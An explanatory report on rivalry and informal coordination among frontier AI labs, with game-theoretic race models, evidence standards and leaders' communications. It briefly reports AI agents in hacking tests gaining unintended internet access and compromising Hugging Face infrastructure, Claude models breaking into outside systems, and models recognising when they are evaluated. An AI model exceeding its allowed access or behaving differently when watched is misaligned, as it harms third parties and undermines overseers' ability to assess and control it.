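# How the leaders of frontier AI labs coordinate and compete, and whether it changes safety practice

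## The labs, their leaders and what counts as evidence

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with Meta and several Chinese developers close behind. Many of their leaders have known one another for years, and some have worked for, funded or sued each other. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. Several warn in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in September 2026 a number of leaders agreed publicly that the industry should slow down. Both the rivalry and these public statements could change safety practice, meaning what a lab does to reduce risk: testing before release, safeguards, security, holding models back, and the staff and computing power it gives to safety. It is hard to establish how much effect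 either has, partly because much of the evidence comes from the companies.

| Lab | Leader | Founded | Ownership in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chairman; Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations | 2010 | Part of Alphabet, Google's parent |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2015 | Private |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2021 | On the Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | 2023, as xAI | Part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 |

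### A shared history

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind. Musk testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI, and that he himself had wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges.

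There are several accounts of why Musk left in February 2018. Legum (2026) wrote in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that Musk cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. In a blog post quoted by Entrepreneur, OpenAI said that Musk put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. OpenAI's lawyer told the 2026 jury that Musk left after failing to get full control. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which it defends as the only way to pay for research on this scale.

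Amodei led a safety team at OpenAI in its early years. He left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually followed him to Anthropic, where she is now president. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) attributes the break to a fear that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Amodei's own explanation, which Contrary Research reproduced, is milder. He described a group who trusted one another and believed both that models would keep improving with more computing power and that computing power alone would not give them good values.

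Musk returned to the field in 2023 with xAI, a for-profit company. He sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. When his lawyers wanted to question an expert about human extinction, the judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same business, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026.

At least twice, people who distrusted a leading lab responded by starting another one. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic's later split from it had sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). The admission reflects badly on him, since he helped start OpenAI, but he had also just lost a lawsuit against the company and may have had reason to criticize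 it. We can't know whether Google alone would have moved more slowly.

### Commercial position in late 2026

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, the company its founders left, in valuation. Its stock market debut on November 19, 2026 was the largest on record, raising $81.3 billion. The first day's closing price valued it at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI's latest private funding round valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, and it may list in 2027.

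Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI took in about $22.4 billion. The OpenAI total is the sum of quarterly figures from the news site The Information, as relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic books the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI books only its own share. Both companies have grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

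Neither position is secure. OpenAI has offered discounts to undercut Anthropic, and Anthropic cut its prices for Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. A late model quickly costs Anthropic money, because more than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Chinese lab Moonshot adds to the pressure by charging half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months.

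The rivals also finance and supply one another. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). A delay at Anthropic could win customers for Google's models but lower the value of Google's stake.

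Company law gives Anthropic some room to put safety before profit because it is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty does not require a minimum level of safety spending or any particular delay.

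Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, differs from the other lab leaders on coordination. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as saying that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace on its own.

### From training to release

A model begins with pretraining, the long and costly stage in which it learns from very large amounts of data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Testers measure what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also try to get around its safeguards. Most leading labs have published a frontier safety policy, which states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. If the results are bad, the company is supposed to hold the model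 back until it has added protections. When it releases the model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

A lab can slow down at almost any point along this path. It can postpone a large training run, make it smaller, or stop it partway. It can also keep a trained model from its own staff, which matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for hacking ability had gained unintended internet access and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Business Standard, those models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to find their maximum ability. Nearer to release, a lab can extend testing, bring in outsiders, or open the model only to selected customers.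 After release, it can still withdraw or retrain the model, at "significant expense," according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

Labs can also spend money at the same points, on evaluators, security staff and computing power for safety research. Time and money partly substitute for each other. Ten testers with good tools may learn more in two weeks than three testers would in six weeks, so a shorter testing period does not by itself prove that a lab tested less.

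More testing has limits too. Anthropic told investors that models may recognize when they are being evaluated, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic admits that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release remains a judgment call.

### Four outcomes to look for

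If rivalry or informal coordination changes safety practice, the change should show up in at least one of four places. (Informal coordination here means rivals adjusting to one another through talks, public statements or shared expectations, without a binding contract or law.)

- Release pace and testing time. Pace is the interval between one major model and the next, which anyone can work out from public dates. Testing time is how long evaluators have a model before the public gets it, and outsiders usually learn that only if the lab or a tester discloses it.
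- Restraint, meaning a decision to delay or withhold a model or a training run. It is unilateral if rivals have promised nothing in return. Announced cases are easy to count, but a lab that quietly shelves a model may leave no public trace.
- Written commitments, chiefly the frontier safety policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' "if-then" commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that its makers expect to revise. On that view a revision is no scandal in itself, and what matters is whether the new text asks more of the company or less.
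- Spending, in money, staff or computing power. Anthropic did not give a figure for safety research in its prospectus. It did say that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July 2026. Such a percentage depends on what the company counts as safety, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

### Why cause is hard to show

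A lab may delay a model because it fears a disaster, is honoring an understanding with its rivals, is short of chips, or finds the model disappointing. From the outside, a delay for extra safety testing looks the same as a delay for engineering trouble. Google, for example, had planned to release an updated version of its flagship Gemini model in June 2026 but still had not done so in August.

OpenAI's slowdown that same August is better documented. The company said it had temporarily slowed scaling because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. By OpenAI's account, competitors played no part in the decision. But Anthropic had just disclosed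 three cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, and Hassabis had published a proposal for an industry standards body in July. Either could have made it easier for OpenAI to slow down, by suggesting that rivals faced the same pressure. The public record doesn't show how much each of these factors influenced the decision.

Regulation can make labs appear to have agreed when they haven't, because a rule that binds every lab will change all of them at about the same time. A company about to sell shares to the public wants new products to show investors, but it also wants to avoid a scandal.

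The timing of a release can also mislead. Anthropic released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei published a September 12 essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. The model had been in development well before the essay appeared, so its release is weak evidence of hypocrisy or of whether the essay changed anything inside the company. Later training runs would be better evidence.

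Statistics offer little help because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and none without rivals to compare them with. Evidence about a single decision is more persuasive, such as a document from the time that gives the reason for it, or a lab's sudden departure from its existing schedule just after a competitor moved. It would also be informative to compare two labs that responded differently to the same incident.

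### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Outside audits deserve the most trust if the auditor has real access and can publish its findings, but they are still rare. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them, but these commitments don't count as audits, and even embedded evaluators depend on the lab for access.

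Legal filings and sworn testimony come next, because lying in them carries penalties. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy, and fear of lawsuits encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights a warning that new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic considers this possible, but not that it has already happened.

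Testimony can be unreliable because of faulty memory or the witness's motives. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, reportedly said in a deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Her testimony is far stronger evidence than a rumor because she spoke under threat of perjury and was in a position to know, but she now runs a competing company. Emails written at the time are often more reliable than recollections offered years later, although in a lawsuit each side chooses which emails to present.

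Press reports that rely on insiders rank third. They can reveal what no company would announce, and they are stronger evidence when several people with different interests confirm the same fact. Their reliability also depends on the source. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors, and one of them said the company had claimed $50 billion in annualized revenue. People close to a fundraising round may want that number to look large. Named critics are easier to assess. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control." Coxon had seen the work from inside, but the warning is a judgment about risk, not a measurement of it.

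Company statements rank last as evidence of conduct, though they are the best source for what a company promised. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old approach, and later that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs. Readers could check these claims against the old and new versions of the policy, which were both public, but they had no comparable way to check how Anthropic had tested the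 model.

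## Why rivals may cut safety even when all of them want more of it

The public record seldom shows why a lab sped up or slowed down. Formal models can't fill that gap, but they make it clearer which circumstances should push rivals to cut safety and what an observer would then see. Most of them start from the problem that a precaution slows the lab that takes it, while part of the benefit goes to everyone else. In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because it fears that the others will, and they all end up with less safety than they wanted.

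Some lab leaders describe their own position in much the same way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

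### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI, and much of the later work builds on it. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's score. Only the winner's system matters, and it works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

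A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Safety can change a score by at most one point, so skill nearly always decides the race when μ is 10, and the most reckless team wins when μ is close to 0.

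Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop trimming when gain and cost are equal:

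s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Adding teams makes the problem worse because each team's recklessness is less likely to matter, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would double to 0.5, but neither team can achieve this by raising its own safety level alone.

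### Why more information can raise the risk

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can take precautions and weak ones take more risk. When every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e with probability s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two teams undercut each other until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, where overtaking is no better for the second team than staying behind. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader only 0.2 ahead therefore runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

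The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance reduces the danger because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. The other two cases differ in how often the winner is reckless. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team happens to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows. If every team's capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close.

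There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The information result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Their model is about states, but the structure is the same. Under this rule, rivals compete less when disclosure shows that they are far apart, and cut safety sharply when it shows that they are level. Public information is riskier than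 private information only when small leads are very decisive. In their worked example, it becomes riskier at about the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 65 percent chance of winning.

The variables are easy to match to the labs. The founding of Anthropic and xAI raised n. Google's stake in Anthropic should lower e between those two, since Google gains something if Anthropic wins. Musk and Altman have spent years in litigation, so e is probably higher between their labs. Nobody has measured these quantities, though, so the percentages in the table aren't estimates of the real odds.

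### The same rivals, round after round

Armstrong and colleagues' teams play once. Labs meet again with every generation of models, and a lab that breaks an understanding this spring will face rivals in the autumn who remember it. Take two labs with these invented payoffs per round, lab A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

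In a single round, racing pays more whatever the other lab does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each lab holds back until the other races, then races forever. Let d, the discount factor, be what a point in the next round is worth today. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). A breach brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which comes to

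d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A lab has reason to keep its side if d, the value it places on the next round relative to this one, is at least 0.5. But if it can race undetected and collect 5 per round for k rounds before its rival responds, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. Both labs therefore have to be more patient the longer a breach stays hidden, with a d of about 0.71 for two hidden rounds, 0.84 for four and 0.92 for eight. Rivals notice an early product launch the same day, but they may not learn for months that a lab has started a larger training run or dropped a test, so an understanding about releases should be easier to keep than one about training.

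This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, since the two models concern different information. The harmful knowledge in Armstrong and colleagues' race is about how strong each team is, while the useful knowledge in the repeated game is about what each lab is doing. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who confirms that a lab has paused will usually also learn how far it had got.

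A new entrant weakens restraint by making it less rewarding. If a third lab takes customers from the two that hold back, and the payoff from mutual restraint falls from 3 to 2, the required d rises to 0.75. If the payoff falls to 1, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors that when an industry with fixed total resources splits into more firms, it devotes a larger share of them to speed.

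A final prize does more damage to cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can threaten retaliation after it, so both labs race in that round. The threat then fails in the round before, and in every earlier round, so the labs race from the start. An uncertain ending does less damage. Suppose d is 0.9 but each round carries a 30 percent chance that some lab wins for good. Retaliation is possible only if the game continues, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is enough to sustain cooperation if a breach is detected after one round, but not if detection takes two, since 0.63 squared is about 0.40. The prize also increases the temptation to race. If the payoff from racing alone were 21 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.9.

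Even where the condition holds, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. If two labs expect each other to race, both will race, whatever the value of d. If their restraint depends on a threat to race forever, a single false alarm would end it permanently.

### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, analyzes the same kind of payoff table. It identifies five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. The first is more confidence that the other company will cooperate. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table above: a larger reward for mutual cooperation (raising the 3), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (raising the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation (lowering the 5), and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (lowering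 the 1).

In their framework, whether trust matters depends on the payoffs. If p is the probability that the other lab holds back, then in a single round with the original payoffs, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p). Racing is worth more at every value of p, so even complete trust doesn't change the decision. But if fines, lawsuits or lost customers reduce the payoff from racing alone (while the other lab holds back) to 2, holding back is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5. The obstacle is then uncertainty about what the other lab will do, more than a conflict of interest, and a credible statement from a rival's chief executive could change the decision. Talk should therefore have the most effect where something else has already made racing alone less profitable, or where the game repeats.

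Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize these companies for failures. They also cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If rivals believe such a promise, losing the race becomes less harmful.

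In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and co-authors introduced a version in which firms copy whatever strategy has worked best for others. A team that skips precautions develops faster than a careful one but risks a setback. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) divides the outcomes into three zones, depending on the probability of that setback. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the formulas put the boundaries at about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, skipping precautions spreads and is also best for the group. Above 78 percent, firms learn to be careful. In between, everyone would be better off with precautions, but firms that skip them do better than careful ones, so others imitate them.

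Safety commitments change this when breaking them carries a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han and co-authors, models firms that can choose whether to enter a mutual pledge and accept a penalty for breaking it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this produced high levels of the behavior that was best for the group in all the zones, including the one where speed is worth the risk. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to be able to detect breaches and impose the penalty.

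A leader can also bargain for restraint. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The agreement can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by walking away.

### When everyone would suffer the same disaster

In the simple repeated game, a breach hurts only the rival, but a catastrophe might also ruin the lab that caused it, which gives even a selfish company some reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this risk in a model of two profit-maximizing firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster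 that would end all profits, and the risk can grow with the gap.

The model's main result is that the equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. In one case, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the effective disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The model assumes that firms count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to the public.

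Secrecy narrows the range of danger levels at which pacing works. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing holds only if this lag is short enough. At high levels it holds however long the lag is, and at low levels it fails even with no lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, who would see a model before its release, could shorten the lag.

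Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives less reason to be hopeful about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops first.

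The role of safety research is disputed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier because a firm then gains less ground by racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) identifies a case where progress on safety backfires, because rivals deploy versions of the technology they would otherwise have considered too risky. In that model, further improvements reliably reduce the total risk only once the technology is already fairly safe. Both models assume that racing doesn't affect how fast safety knowledge grows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing can slow that growth, since researchers get less time with systems at each level of capability before the next arrives.

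Labs may also rush for reasons other than rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the harm a lab's risk-taking does to others, and competition for the prize. A lab with no rival could still move too fast because it is impatient or because the public would bear much of the damage.

### What people do in a simulated race

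Evidence about actual behavior is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

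The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But in an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the opponent's last choice did predict them. In the full statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just chosen it.

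The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely when both players had just chosen Safe, but the effect was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048), and it did not carry over to players who had just chosen Unsafe. The experiment also differs in an important way from the AI scenario people worry about, because a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. In the short run, two Safe players also earned less than two Unsafe players (1.0 each per round versus 2.0), according to the payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). So the experiment is decent evidence that people answer risk-taking with risk-taking, but it can't show whether they would do so if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

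*Humans Are More Diverse* tested leading language models in the same game, including versions with more than two companies. The models tended toward extreme policies, whereas people's choices varied, so the models are poor stand-ins for human decision-makers.

### Where the assumptions may fail

In all these models, safety puts a lab at a disadvantage in the race, but it can also help sell a product. A bank may pay more for an AI model that doesn't leak its data, and Anthropic's idea of a race to the top relies partly on such customers. Zuckerberg's view that every lab already has the incentive to move at a safe pace implies that a lab wouldn't benefit from racing on its own. Askell and colleagues accept that markets reward safety when buyers can judge it, but they doubt that buyers of complex AI systems can. Markets also give labs little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.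 Competition is therefore likely to do more for reliability and privacy than for precautions against helping a stranger build a weapon.

A lead may not be decisive. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that companies entering a market late can often copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes. They also wrote that AI may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, and called the case for a definite endpoint speculative. In 2026, open models lagged closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that leads don't last. But Anthropic depended on its newest models for most of its revenue, so even a brief lead was worth a lot of money.

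Leaders can also overestimate their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would have done nothing to help create one. An AI lab that overestimates a competitor's unreleased model could likewise cut its testing to beat a launch that the competitor isn't about to make.

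Finally, most of the models have two players who agree about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the two-player setup among its own limitations. Disagreement about the danger may matter more than the number of players. A lab that considers catastrophe unlikely sees less to lose from racing, and a cautious rival that knows this has less reason to expect cooperation.

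### What the models predict

| Model | What an observer should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Testing gets shorter when the top two labs draw level, and longer when one pulls clear or two merge |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | News that a rival is close leads to cuts mainly when labs think a small lead will settle the race |
| Stafford and colleagues | Where enmity is high, a capable lab slightly behind takes the largest risks, and becomes more careful once it catches up |
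| The repeated game | Restraint lasts longer on release dates than on training runs, and collapses after a breach comes to light |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Labs slow down without a binding agreement once they believe the danger to themselves is high enough |
| *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* | Pledges with penalties change conduct more than pledges without them |
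| Fernández Domingos and Han | A lab drops a precaution soon after a rival visibly does, with little regard to the level of risk |

Some of these predictions conflict. When a strong second-place lab catches up with the leader, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies less safety, while Stafford and colleagues' implies more if the two labs are bitter rivals. Comparing both labs' testing times before and after such a change would be a fair test of the two models, provided that neither lab had simply become faster at testing. The prediction about training runs is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they often can't see when a run began or what the lab had planned.

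## How lab leaders talk to one another about safety

A rival's promise can affect a lab's decisions only if the lab hears and believes it. Leaders of frontier labs can reach one another in at least six ways.

| Channel | What it can convey | Who can see it | Whether it can carry a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private calls, messages and meetings | Plans, fears, offers to slow down if others do | The participants, unless a court or a leak reveals more | Yes, but it rests on each person's word |
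| Shared stages at summits | Broad views and willingness to cooperate | Everyone | Weakly, since speakers rarely give details |
| Jointly signed statements | Wording that every signer can accept | Everyone | Yes, usually without a penalty |
| Public posts | Positions, replies and criticism | Everyone, including customers and regulators | Yes, for the writer's own company |
| Contact between researchers | Test results and methods | The researchers, and the public if they publish | Only if their employers agree |
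| Staff who change labs | Know-how, and reasons for leaving | The new employer, within confidentiality rules | No |

### Private messages and meetings

Most of the private messages now on record come from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the May 2015 email that proposed a rival to Google, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Musk that he and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship." Sutskever added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI carried the same danger. Both emails are about a competing lab, and neither was sent to anyone there.

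By February 2023, Musk and Altman were on opposite sides. Altman texted Musk that Musk's public attacks hurt, and argued that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else from gaining unilateral control (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Musk apologized for the hurt but said "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). They were arguing about safety, but neither proposed in these texts that the other do anything differently.

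In another email from the case, Altman gave rivalry as a reason for a release. He told OpenAI's board in October 2022 that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does." He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money (reproduced in Willison, 2026). But OpenAI published no open language model until August 2025, so the email is evidence only of what Altman wanted.

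These messages are a small and biased sample. OpenAI, for example, published its own selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Musk's argument with Larry Page is publicly known because Musk described it. No comparable correspondence between Altman and Amodei, or between Amodei and Hassabis, has become public.

Meetings between the leaders leave even less of a public record. In June 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman attended a closed lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, unnamed sources told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition on AI rules, while Altman wanted an international forum with shared testing standards. Since so many politicians were present, the three may have been lobbying governments more than negotiating with one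 another.

The best-supported case of private talks came that September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cited people familiar with discussions among the three companies. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed they had been talking about safety for weeks. Confirmation from a named executive makes it fairly certain the talks took place, although he works for one of the participants. What each company offered is still unknown.

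Altman had hinted at something of the kind on September 11. When an interviewer from Fortune asked why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a safety plan, he said, "I think that will happen," and added that he would not "pre-announce private discussions" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He did not say whether he meant a meeting, a plan or both. Bloomberg reported that he had told staff that week that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree. Musk had also called for such meetings over the summer, in his interview with *The Economist*.

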